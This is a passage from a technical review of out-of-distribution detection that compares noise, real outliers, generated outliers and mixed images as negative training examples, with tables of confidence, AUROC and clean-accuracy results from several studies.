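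Hein and colleagues tested the networks with a stronger search, using 200 steps instead of 40. The table gives mean confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the lowest possible value is 10%. Test errors on ordinary images hardly changed.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (in-distribution) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
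| Smoothed noise, altered by the search | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms (from LSUN) | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet, without similar classes | 75.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% |

CEDA lowered confidence on smoothed noise to its minimum, but the search raised it back to 98.5% with images that still look like noise. A network trained on noise can therefore seem safe when tested on noise and fail a slightly harder test. ACET withstood the longer search, but that search covers only the neighbourhood of noise images, and its failure doesn't prove that the network is unconfident on every image there. Later methods replace the search with a proof. The ACET network also became confident again when the experimenters multiplied the pixel values of noise by a large enough constant.

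Results on real images were mixed. Both methods greatly reduced confidence on house numbers, which were not used in training, but had little effect on photographs of objects or classrooms. Networks trained on other datasets show a similar pattern. When house numbers were the ordinary data, confidence on classrooms fell from 72.2% to 36.4% with CEDA and 14.8% with ACET, and confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 73.2% to 55.1% and 43.5%, respectively. For a network trained on MNIST digits, CEDA reduced confidence on greyscale photographs from 49.2% to 10.5%, but on handwritten letters only from 82.1% to 78.7%. Hein and colleagues note that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images have a similar structure to the ordinary ones. Training on noise helped mainly with far OOD inputs.

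### Why noise failed in another experiment

Hendrycks and colleagues also used images distorted with noise as negative examples, but reached the opposite conclusion. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting new kinds of OOD input. They give no figures for this trial. They also say that ordinary images with added Gaussian noise don't teach a network to generalise when the ordinary data are complex.

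One possible explanation is that the two groups measured different things, but on house numbers CEDA improved both measures. Hendrycks and colleagues judge a network by how well it separates OOD from ordinary inputs, while most of the figures above are mean confidences. Lower confidence on unfamiliar images helps a detector little if confidence on ordinary images falls equally. Hein and colleagues also report AUROC, which measures this separation, and CEDA raised it from 85.0% to 97.8% on house numbers.

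The choice of test set explains more. On the four real datasets in the table, CEDA raised the CIFAR-10 network's average AUROC from 85.9% to 88.6%. Without the house numbers, the average fell slightly, from 86.2% to 85.6%. A researcher who tested CEDA only on photographs would also have concluded that the network detected nothing new. But the choice of test set can't be the whole explanation, because the main CIFAR-10 experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues include house numbers. If they used the same test sets in the noise trial, they would probably have noticed an improvement as large as CEDA's.

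The remaining possible explanation is the kind of noise, which differed a lot between the two experiments. A photograph of a cat with added noise still shows a cat, and only the grain distinguishes it from the ordinary training images. The network can therefore minimise both losses by detecting grain and otherwise classifying as before. It would treat a clean photograph of a house number as ordinary, because the photograph has no grain. Smoothed noise contains no object and little grain, so a network trained to reject it has to use some other cue, perhaps the lack of sharp detail, which plain digits on a flat background may partly share. This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment compared the two kinds of noise on the same network.

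A recent study suggests that the improvement on house numbers was less reliable than it looked. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained CEDA and ACET networks again as baselines for their own method. The table compares mean confidence on house numbers in the two studies.

| Ordinary data | Study | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
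|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2026 | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 57.0% | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2026 | 48.3% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, most of the improvement disappeared, and with CIFAR-100 both methods made the network more confident on house numbers. CEDA did somewhat better than before on other images. With CIFAR-10, it lowered confidence on classroom images from 77.2% to 60.7% and on CIFAR-100 images from 86.0% to 80.2%.

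The new networks may have been trained on different noise from the original ones. The new CIFAR-10 network with CEDA had a confidence of 10.0% on uniform noise but 60.5% on a second set of noise images, whereas the original CEDA network had the minimum confidence on smoothed noise. The results for the second set may be unreliable, because its figures for the house-number networks are mostly identical to those for ordinary house numbers, which looks like a copying error. Whatever the cause, how a network responds to house numbers after training on noise seems to depend on details of the training.

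In 2026, Tang and colleagues reported results for a larger network and larger images. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on ImageNet and tested it on five sets of unfamiliar photographs. Ordinary training gave mean confidences between 35.8% and 48.3%. CEDA and ACET changed these by at most 1.2 percentage points, and sometimes raised them.

This is what one would expect if noise is too far from photographs. Tang and colleagues measured the distance between CIFAR-10 and the negative examples of several methods by comparing the features a pretrained network extracts from each set of images. The distance was 7.25 for CEDA's noise and 7.49 for ACET's altered noise, compared with 5.73 for the web photographs used in outlier exposure.

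Learning can transfer better in the other direction, from photographs to noise. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with web photographs as negative examples, its AUROC on Rademacher noise rose from 79.9% to 99.8%, although the network had not trained on noise. But for a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, AUROC rose only from 62.0% to 65.1%.

### Scrambled and blended digits

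If plain noise is too unlike the ordinary data, a cheap alternative is to build negative examples from the data itself. Roos did this for MNIST with a reject class, which he calls a null class, and three kinds of null sample:

- uniform noise
- mixed digits, each the average of two digits from different classes
- shuffled digits, made by cutting a digit into square tiles and rearranging them, with tiles from 1 to 14 pixels wide

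He began with a toy problem in which each image has only three pixels, so he could plot the whole input space as a cube. There are two classes, an upward and a downward ramp in brightness. A network trained only on ramps divided the entire cube between the two classes. When uniform noise replaced half of the training examples, the two regions shrank to fit closely around the real ramps, and the network labelled the rest of the cube null.

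A few thousand random points fill the cube of possible images well when each image has three pixels, but not when it has 784. The average brightness of a 784-pixel uniform-noise image is almost always between 0.47 and 0.53, while a digit is mostly black. A network could therefore reject nearly all such noise by brightness alone, without learning a tight boundary around any digit.

The test on MNIST used adversarially altered digits rather than images of unfamiliar things. Roos made them with the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which shifts every pixel by the same amount ε, and counted how often a network gave an altered digit the wrong digit label. He trained 30 networks for every combination of null samples:

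- Uniform noise alone did only slightly better than ordinary training.
- With mixed digits, the networks made few such errors up to an ε of about 0.6.
- With shuffled digits, they made few at about 0.5 and above.
- With both mixed and shuffled digits, they made almost none at any ε from 0 to 1.

His explanation is geometric. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so each digit lies close to a corner of a 784-dimensional cube. An adversarial shift moves it along the cube's faces towards another corner. A mixed digit has grey pixels wherever the two digits it combines differ, which puts it on a face between corners, where small and medium shifts end up. A shuffled digit keeps the original black and white values, so it lies near a corner that belongs to no digit, and large shifts end up near such corners. Training on each type of null sample therefore protects the classifier in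 the region those samples occupy, as it did with the fooling images.

The networks kept an accuracy of about 99% on unaltered digits, slightly lower than with ordinary training. But the best of them achieved their low error rate by rejecting nearly every image with an ε above 0.1, including many that a person can easily read. Training on null samples led the networks to accept only very clean digits, which is the covariate-shift problem from the first section.

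The attack was also mild, because Roos computed the alterations on the ordinary network and then tested the null-trained networks on the same images. An attacker with access to a null-trained network could search directly for images that fool it. The fifteen rounds of evolution on MNIST were a search of this kind, and they give little reason to expect a reject class to withstand one.

### Refreshing the noise during training

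Two papers from 2025 return to the idea of replenishing a reject class with images from the classifier itself. Suhail, Shaik and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start with a reject class of Gaussian noise. After every pass through the training data, they invert the classifier by training a second network, a generator, to produce images that the classifier assigns to each of its classes. Early in training, the inverted images look like noise, and the program adds them to the reject class for the next pass. As the classifier improves, the images come to resemble real training images.

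Once some of the inverted images are good examples, adding them all would teach the classifier to reject good examples. A later version, *TIE* (Suhail, Afroz and Sethi, 2025), adds an inverted image only if the classifier is unusually uncertain about it. The program computes an uncertainty score for every training image, which is zero when one class has all the probability and one when all classes are equally probable. The cut-off is the mean of these scores plus half their standard deviation. The experiments ran for 20 passes and added about 1,000 images per class in each pass.

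A reject class of noise images that stay the same throughout training achieves little by comparison. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that a CIFAR-10 network put in the reject class.

| Test images | Fixed reject class | Refreshed reject class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 46.9% | 97.8% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 36.8% | 95.7% |
| House numbers | 25.1% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.2% | 83.6% |
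| Tiny ImageNet | 37.0% | 81.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 84.7% with the fixed class and 85.5% with the refreshed one. If these figures hold up, images made by inverting a classifier are much better negative examples than noise, and they require no outside data.

The refreshed network's result for CIFAR-100 is surprisingly good, however. It caught 83.6% of the images, whereas the reject class that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on real photographs caught only 28.0%. Bitterwolf and colleagues allowed their network to reject 5% of ordinary images, while the refreshed network, with an accuracy of 85.5%, may have rejected up to 14.5%. A looser threshold for the Bitterwolf network would narrow the gap, but probably not close it. Suhail and colleagues also used small networks of their own design, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 is well below the roughly 95% that standard ones reach.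 The method needs a test on a standard network, compared with real photographs as negative examples and with the same threshold for both.

The refreshed reject class is also poorly suited to fooling images. The evolutionary experiments collected images on which the classifier was wrongly confident, whereas the cut-off in the later version keeps an inverted image out of the reject class if the classifier is confident about it, even when the image is meaningless. All the test images came from standard datasets, so the tests don't show whether a search could still find meaningless images that the finished network labels with confidence.

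## Real and generated outliers as negative examples

Photographs are almost as easy to collect as noise, and they contain the edges, textures and objects that noise lacks. Outlier exposure (OE) uses a large, varied set of such real data as negative examples during training, in the hope that the network will also learn to reject other kinds of OOD input. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the method, they tested for this by using different datasets for the training and test outliers.

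### Ten more epochs with web photographs

They began with a trained classifier. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this was a Wide ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, trained for 100 epochs (passes through the labelled data). They then trained it for ten more epochs on labelled images and outliers together, with the uniform target and λ = 0.5. The learning rate started at 0.001, a hundredth of the initial rate in the original training, so the extra training changed the network only gently.

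The outliers for the CIFAR and house-number classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures from the web. Classifiers for Tiny ImageNet and for Places365, a set of scenes in 365 categories, needed sharper images, so their outliers came from the roughly 22,000 classes of the full ImageNet, excluding the images in ImageNet-1k. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ using separate outliers, which were noise and altered training images. Some of the altered images were averages of two photographs, some had inverted colours, and some were made of 16 shuffled tiles.

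The table gives the share of ordinary images that the softmax baseline wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. Each figure is an average over eight or nine test sets.

| Ordinary data | Before OE | After OE |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% |

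Some of the improvement was on inputs quite unlike the training outliers. The house-number classifier had trained with web photographs as outliers, but its false alarms fell from 11.4% to 0.3% when the test outliers were icons and emojis. Training a CIFAR-10 network with outliers from the start worked even better, with 6.2% false alarms, but took more time and sometimes more memory.

The method also worked on text. Hendrycks and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to sort newsgroup posts by topic, questions by type and film reviews by sentiment, then trained them for two more epochs with sentences from Wikipedia as outliers. The test outliers included emails, restaurant reviews and image captions. At a threshold that detected 90% of the test outliers, the share of in-distribution texts wrongly flagged as outliers fell from 42.4% to 4.9% for the newsgroup posts, from 43.5% to 0.8%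 for the questions and from 74.9% to 27.3% for the film reviews.

Hendrycks and colleagues also scored inputs to networks trained this way by the uniform-target loss itself, which uses all the predicted probabilities instead of only the largest. This helped most when there were many classes. On Tiny ImageNet, false alarms fell from 14.0% to 7.5%, and the AUROC for Gaussian noise rose from 76.5% to 97.1%.

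Outlier exposure also improved calibration when half of the test inputs were OOD and any label for them counted as wrong. With temperature scaling alone, a CIFAR-10 network's confidence typically differed from its accuracy by 19.4 percentage points. Adding outlier exposure reduced the gap to 9.3 points.

Training on outliers can also help models that don't sort images into classes. PixelCNN++, a model that estimates how probable an image is, was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs but rated images of house numbers as more probable. Its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 15.8%, far worse than guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues then trained it to give outliers a lower probability than ordinary images by at least a fixed margin, and the AUROC rose to 75.8%.

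### Variety matters more than quantity

The experiments often used only about 1% of the 80 million pictures, and cutting the outliers to 50,000 images made almost no difference. The variety of the outliers mattered more. Hendrycks and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from 10, 30, 50 or more of the CIFAR-100 classes. They measured detection by average precision, which summarises the share of flagged inputs that are really OOD across all thresholds. With one OOD input for every five ordinary ones, guessing would score about 17%. Ten outlier classes gave 78.5%, thirty gave 85.1% and fifty gave 85.3%. Further classes added very little.

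Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, found a similar but smaller effect. They sorted outliers into five groups by variety. The most varied group gave the best detection, but the error rates of all five groups were within about three percentage points of each other.

Outliers also have to be close enough to the ordinary data that the network can't separate the two using a trivial cue. In the text experiments, detection improved considerably when Hendrycks and colleagues preprocessed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the ordinary text. Concentrating on close outliers has a drawback, though. When training gave extra weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network, detection of the hardest test inputs improved, but detection of noise got slightly worse.

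Even with varied outliers, some near-OOD inputs remained as hard to detect as before:

| Ordinary data | Unfamiliar test images | False alarms before OE | After OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 43.5% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.9% | 62.1% |
| Places365 | 69 other types of scene | 87.3% | 87.5% |

A CIFAR-100 classifier has to accept pickup trucks, which are one of its classes, but reject the cars and other trucks in CIFAR-10. Unseen types of scene are similarly hard to reject because they contain the same streets, walls and furniture as the familiar ones. Training the network to be less confident on unrelated web photographs does little to teach it such fine distinctions.

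The training and test outliers were also less separate than they sound. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images, but not all other pictures of the same kinds of object. A CIFAR-10 classifier may therefore have trained on pictures of apples and bottles before being tested on the apples and bottles in CIFAR-100. This could have contributed to the improvement in the first row of the table, but it can't be sufficient, since the CIFAR-100 classifier trained on the same collection and hardly improved at rejecting CIFAR-10 images.

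Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, tested near OOD more strictly. They trained each classifier to tell apart models of aircraft, models of car, species of butterfly or species of North American bird, and held out some models or species for testing. For outliers, they used web photographs, after removing 491,000 pictures of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the bird classifier rejected 98.0% of aircraft, cars and butterflies with outlier exposure, up from 68.7% without it. But its rejection rate for birds of unseen species fell from 22.4% to 21.4%. The other classifiers' rejection rates for unseen aircraft, cars and butterflies also fell, by one to four percentage points.

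To see why, Zhang and colleagues plotted the features an ordinary classifier computed for each type of image. The web photographs surrounded the region containing images from the other three datasets, even though they showed none of the same objects. Unseen species and models were spread over a much wider area, often next to or inside the clusters of familiar classes, where there were few or no outliers.

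### Generating outliers near the boundary

If real outliers leave this area empty, a program might generate images to fill it. Kimin Lee and colleagues tried this in 2018, before outlier exposure, with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell these from real images. Lee and colleagues trained the generator to make images that resembled the training data but left the classifier unsure of their class. Such images should lie near the edge of the ordinary data. They trained the classifier at the same time, using the generated images as negative examples, so the generator's task changed as the classifier improved, and vice versa.

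Hendrycks and colleagues reran Lee and colleagues' GAN method with the published code. On CIFAR-10, the GAN images raised the average AUROC only from 88.1% to 89.6%, and false alarms increased from 32.3% to 37.3%. Outlier exposure with web photographs then gave the same network an AUROC of 97.2% and 11.8% false alarms. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the GAN method, because Lee and colleagues had tuned a separate network for each test set, while Hendrycks and colleagues used one network with the default settings for all of them. But a system in use can't be tuned for OOD inputs that nobody has seen yet.

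Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), by Xuefeng Du and colleagues (2022), generates outliers as feature vectors instead of images. It treats the feature vectors of each class as a Gaussian cloud, estimates the cloud's centre and spread, and draws points from its sparse edge. The last layers of the network then learn to treat these points as outliers. This takes little compute and needs no outside data, but real features may not form Gaussian clouds, especially with many classes.

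### Mixing outliers with ordinary images

Zhang and colleagues instead fill the gap with mixtures of real images. Their method, MixOE, combines a labelled image with an outlier, either by averaging the pixels or by pasting a rectangle of one over the other. If *m* is the labelled image's share of the mixture, the training target is

*m* × (correct label) + (1 − *m*) × (equal probability for every class)

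Suppose a three-class network trains on a picture that is 60% cat and 40% street. The target for "cat" is 0.6 + 0.4/3 = 0.73, and the targets for "dog" and "horse" are 0.13 each. The share *m* varies at random between mixtures, so the network learns to lower its confidence gradually as an image becomes less like the ordinary data. Plain outlier exposure is the special case where *m* is always zero.

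The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that the pasting version and plain outlier exposure each reject when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary images, averaged over three choices of the unseen classes. The far images come from the other three datasets.

| Classifier | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | OE | MixOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Far | 71.2% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Aircraft | Unseen models | 21.4% | 20.1% | 29.5% |
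| Cars | Far | 87.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Cars | Unseen models | 56.1% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
| Butterflies | Far | 88.5% | 93.4% | 93.9% |
| Butterflies | Unseen species | 32.8% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Birds | Far | 68.7% | 98.0% | 91.9% |
| Birds | Unseen species | 22.4% | 21.4% | 26.7% |

Only MixOE improved on ordinary training in every row of the comparison. With the bird classifier, however, it still missed nearly three quarters of the unseen birds and improved less than outlier exposure did on far images.

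The outliers are needed for this result. Mixing only ordinary images with each other helped less with unseen models and species, and rarely helped with far images. Adding that kind of mixing to plain outlier exposure was worse than ordinary training, which uses neither, and lowered the rejection rate on near images by up to 20 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to conflicting training targets. A blend of two ordinary images can have features similar to those of a web photograph, but the network is trained to assign the blend confidently to its two classes and to give every class equal probability for the photograph.

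### Making outliers harder by changing their pixels

Another approach starts with a real outlier and changes its pixels until the network becomes more confident about it. Zhu and colleagues' DivOE does this to a fraction of each batch of outliers, using essentially the same step-by-step search that ACET performs around noise. The network then trains on the altered and unaltered outliers together.

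Altering the whole batch of outliers could make detection worse, so it was important to leave some unaltered. Very large changes brought the results back to about the level of plain outlier exposure.

Zhu and colleagues compared DivOE with several of the other methods. They trained the CIFAR networks with outliers from Tiny ImageNet and tested them on images of textures and scenes. The table gives the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

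| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence | 52.2% | 79.7% | 75.2% |
| Ordinary training, energy | 32.8% | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| VOS | 34.3% | 70.9% | 74.0% |
| OE | 13.8% | 27.7% | 61.9% |
| MixOE | 13.6% | 35.3% | 70.1% |
| DivOE | 11.7% | 24.8% | 60.1% |

Real outliers made by far the largest difference. VOS did about as well as an ordinary network with the energy score, and DivOE's altered outliers improved on plain ones by two or three percentage points. MixOE did worse than plain outlier exposure on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but it was designed for fine distinctions, such as those between species, which textures and scenes don't test. On ImageNet, even the best method accepted most of the OOD images.

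Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, apply a similar alteration to generated images, so they need no outside photographs. Their GAN has learned only from the ordinary training data. They feed it random numbers from a wider range than usual, which makes it produce distorted images, and collect about 10,000 of these as outliers. During the classifier's ten epochs of extra training, each outlier takes a single step in the direction that lowers its energy:

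altered outlier = outlier − ε × sign of the energy gradient

The step lowers the outlier's energy. Familiar inputs have low energy, so the altered image is harder for the network to distinguish from them, though no harder for a person. The network then learns to assign equal probability to every class for the altered image.

With the energy score, an ordinary CIFAR-100 network had an average AUROC of 81.8%. Training on unaltered GAN outliers raised this to 84.4%, and training on altered ones raised it to 93.7%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 86.9%, 93.8% and 96.8%.

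Much of that improvement didn't require an adversarial step. When Botschen and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the GAN outliers instead, the AUROC reached 91.1% on CIFAR-100 and 96.6% on CIFAR-10. Two of their eight test sets were pure noise, so the noisy outliers probably raised the average partly by resembling the test images. On CIFAR-100, all the versions did worse as the test images became more like the ordinary ones, but the adversarial version declined least.

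The adversarial step helped more clearly when an attacker altered the test outliers to raise the network's confidence. When the changes were large enough, plain outlier exposure did worse than guessing on some test sets, while the network trained on altered outliers still did better than guessing. However, the attack used only one gradient step, so an attack with more steps might be more effective.

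Botschen and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that training with a longer search consistently gave worse detection than training with one step. DivOE uses several steps, but it starts from real photographs and leaves some unaltered. Neither group tested the other's outliers, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

### How far the rejection carries over

A reject class labelled "anything else" would be most useful if a network could learn it from a few examples. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested this by training a network to recognise two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the reject class. They then showed it the other CIFAR-100 classes and compared its performance on each with a language model's measure of how similar the class names were in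 meaning.

The network rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. It had evidently learned a boundary between porcupines and things like cups, and hamsters fall on the porcupine side. Li and colleagues conclude that a reject class works only when its training examples are very similar to the OOD inputs the classifier later receives. They consider this unrealistic for applications such as self-driving cars.

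The experiment shows only that a network can train on outliers without learning the general idea of "none of the classes". It used just two outlier classes, neither of them an animal, whereas detection levelled off at thirty for Hendrycks and colleagues. A network trained with dogs and birds in its reject class might well have rejected the hamsters.

Li and colleagues had mixed results with a larger set of outliers. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with photographs from 597 ImageNet classes as outliers, which improved its detection on most test sets of unfamiliar content. Detection did not improve on MNIST digits, probably because plain digits look so different from photographs. Training with outliers can therefore fail to help when an input is too different from the outliers, as well as when it is too similar to the ordinary data. However, the house-number classifier learned to reject emojis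 even though they were also very different from its outliers.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested whether outlier exposure works as well on larger, more realistic problems as it does on small images. Outlier exposure with 300,000 random web images raised the average AUROC for CIFAR-10 over six standard test sets from 93.4% to 98.6%, which leaves little room for improvement. They then trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and on collections of birds, cars and aircraft, and tested them on classes left out of training. They tried two sets of outliers, Places, which contains scenes, and YFCC15M, which contains about 15 million varied photographs from Flickr. The table gives AUROC, with the largest logit as the score. "Easy" unseen classes differ more from the familiar ones than "hard" ones do.

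| Ordinary data | Unseen classes | Ordinary training | OE with Places | OE with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Easy | 80.3% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet | Hard | 75.1% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
| Birds | Easy | 88.3% | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| Birds | Hard | 79.3% | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Cars | Easy | 94.0% | 91.0% | 84.0% |
| Cars | Hard | 82.2% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| Aircraft | Easy | 90.7% | 88.4% | 74.2% |
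| Aircraft | Hard | 82.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% |

Outlier exposure improved detection only on ImageNet with Places as the outlier set. In every other case, detection was worse than with ordinary training, by as much as 16 percentage points. The larger and more varied outlier set did worse than the Places scenes on all eight tests, so variety alone doesn't ensure good detection.

Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the distance between the training outliers and the test images. They measured the distance from each OOD image's features to those of its nearest neighbours among the training outliers. Detection was worse when the average distance was greater, on both the small and the large problems. The training images most similar to the textures and scenes in the CIFAR-10 tests were outliers, whereas on the large problems the most similar images often came from the ordinary data. Replacing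 the 300,000 random images with YFCC15M also made detection worse on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the original success was partly due to a lucky match between training and test outliers.

This fits the better ImageNet results of Zhu and colleagues, who drew their outliers from ImageNet's own larger collection of classes. Those outliers have the same style as the ordinary images and show similar kinds of object. Someone who knows roughly what unfamiliar inputs a system will receive can collect similar outliers, and the CIFAR-10 figures indicate how well that can work. Without this knowledge, good results on a standard benchmark are a poor guide to how the system will perform.

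An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why the choice of outliers matters so much. In the features of networks trained on ImageNet, they identified the few directions that best separated ordinary images from one OOD dataset. Restricting a detector to those directions improved its results on that dataset but worsened them on others, such as textures and photographs of plants and animals. A network trained on one set of outliers may likewise learn to rely on cues that are of little use for detecting another.

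Large pretrained networks can benefit from a similar match without any training on negative examples. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks on ImageNet-OOD, a test set of ImageNet-21K classes that are not in ImageNet-1k. Networks trained first on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet-1k did best. Their AUROC was much higher than that of networks with nearly the same accuracy, most likely because they had already learned to recognise many of the test classes.

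## How much accuracy is lost on real data

To measure how much accuracy a classifier loses by learning to reject noise or unrelated photographs, researchers train the same network with and without these negative examples and compare clean accuracy. The difference is usually less than one percentage point, and sometimes the network trained with negative examples is more accurate.

Clean accuracy counts only wrong labels on images that resemble the training data. The system also fails users when it rejects valid inputs, mislabels familiar objects that look slightly different from the training images, or doesn't report low confidence when a label is probably wrong.

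### Clean accuracy

Hein and colleagues trained each of their networks once on ordinary data alone, once with CEDA and once with ACET, the two methods that use smoothed noise. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, for MNIST and ResNets for the other datasets. They trained every version with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that by itself reduces overconfidence. Hendrycks and colleagues compared Wide ResNets with and without outlier exposure to web photographs.

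Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a ResNet-18 to identify diseases in photographs of apple leaves. The negative examples were 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a collection of images that ImageNet classifiers tend to mislabel with high confidence. Shah tried a reject class, outlier exposure, the energy margin and WOODS, which learns from an unlabelled mixture of ordinary and OOD images while limiting the loss on labelled images.

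The table gives clean accuracy. For the apple leaves, this is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the five classes.

| Ordinary data | Network | Negative training | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | CEDA, noise | 99.49% | 99.26% | −0.23 |
| MNIST | LeNet | ACET, noise | 99.49% | 99.34% | −0.15 |
| House numbers | ResNet | CEDA, noise | 96.47% | 96.50% | +0.03 |
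| House numbers | ResNet | ACET, noise | 96.47% | 96.48% | +0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | CEDA, noise | 91.13% | 91.13% | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | ACET, noise | 91.13% | 91.56% | +0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | CEDA, noise | 68.03% | 67.26% | −0.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | ACET, noise | 68.03% | 67.76% | −0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | OE in ten extra epochs, web photographs | 94.84% | 94.73% | −0.11 |
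| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | OE from the start, web photographs | 94.84% | 95.74% | +0.90 |
| Apple leaves | ResNet-18 | Reject class, ImageNet-O | 93.4% | 94.4% | +1.0 |
| Apple leaves | ResNet-18 | OE, ImageNet-O | 93.4% | 93.6% | +0.2 |
| Apple leaves | ResNet-18 | Energy margin, ImageNet-O | 93.4% | 92.3% | −1.1 |
| Apple leaves | ResNet-18 | WOODS, ImageNet-O and unlabelled leaves | 93.4% | 91.6% | −1.8 |

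Many of these differences could be due to chance. The MNIST and CIFAR test sets contain 10,000 images each, so the 0.11-point loss from extra epochs of outlier exposure is 11 images. If two networks each have an independent 5% chance of mislabelling each image, their error counts will typically differ by about 30. Real networks tend to fail on the same difficult images, which makes the difference smaller, but accuracy also varies with the random starting weights and the order of the training images. None of the three studies reports how much accuracy varied between repeated training runs.

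The same rough calculation applies to the noise experiments. On CIFAR-100, CEDA made 77 more errors, where chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 66. On CIFAR-10, ACET made 43 fewer, where chance would typically produce a difference of 40. On MNIST, CEDA raised the number of errors from 51 to 74, about twice the difference expected by chance. One such result among eight comparisons is weak evidence of a real loss of accuracy, but if the loss is real, a digit reader would make about 45% more errors.

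Using outlier exposure throughout training gave 90 fewer errors, about three times the typical chance difference, so this gain is harder to attribute to chance. Hendrycks and colleagues say that training this way tends to give lower error rates than adding outliers at the end. The accuracy loss from adding outliers at the end was small partly because they chose λ to keep it small, and a larger λ might have increased it.

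In a similar experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet photographs as outliers, and its clean accuracy was significantly lower than with ordinary training. The text doesn't give the size of the drop. Both experiments used a λ of 0.5 and included outliers from the start of training, but the network that Hendrycks and colleagues trained gained accuracy. The networks and outliers differed, so the same loss term with the same weight can evidently raise or lower accuracy.

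### The apple-leaf classifier

Standard benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 consist of small pictures of very different objects. Shah's apple-leaf dataset is a more realistic test because its classes look alike and some are rare. It has 15,675 photographs of leaves that are healthy or have scab, rust, frog-eye leaf spot or powdery mildew. The network was pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on 8,527 of the photographs.

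Most of the one-point accuracy gain in Shah's network with a reject class came from replacing softmax with sigmoids. The network had six independent sigmoid outputs, five for the leaf classes and one for everything else. A network with five sigmoids and no negative examples reached 94.2%, so the negative examples added only 0.2 points. Shah doesn't explain how leaves that the network puts in the reject class count toward accuracy.

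Chance matters more here than on CIFAR-10, because the test set contains only 3,135 leaves, of which 237 have powdery mildew. Each class counts equally towards balanced accuracy, so a single mildew leaf changes the result by 0.08 points. The 0.2-point gain from outlier exposure equals labelling two or three more of these leaves correctly. Two equally good networks would typically differ by up to about 0.7 points, so the energy margin's loss of 1.1 points could be due to chance, but WOODS's loss of 1.8 points probably isn't.

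Losing about one point of accuracy may be worth it for better detection. On photographs of flowers, which resemble leaves more than the other test images do, the reject class reached an AUROC of 99.9%, the energy margin 95.2%, outlier exposure 82.6% and WOODS 76.2%. The improvement over ordinary training is less clear, because the softmax baseline's AUROC on flowers is 41.5% in Shah's table but 58% in the text. The two figures add up to about 100%, as they would if one had been calculated with the scores in reverse order.

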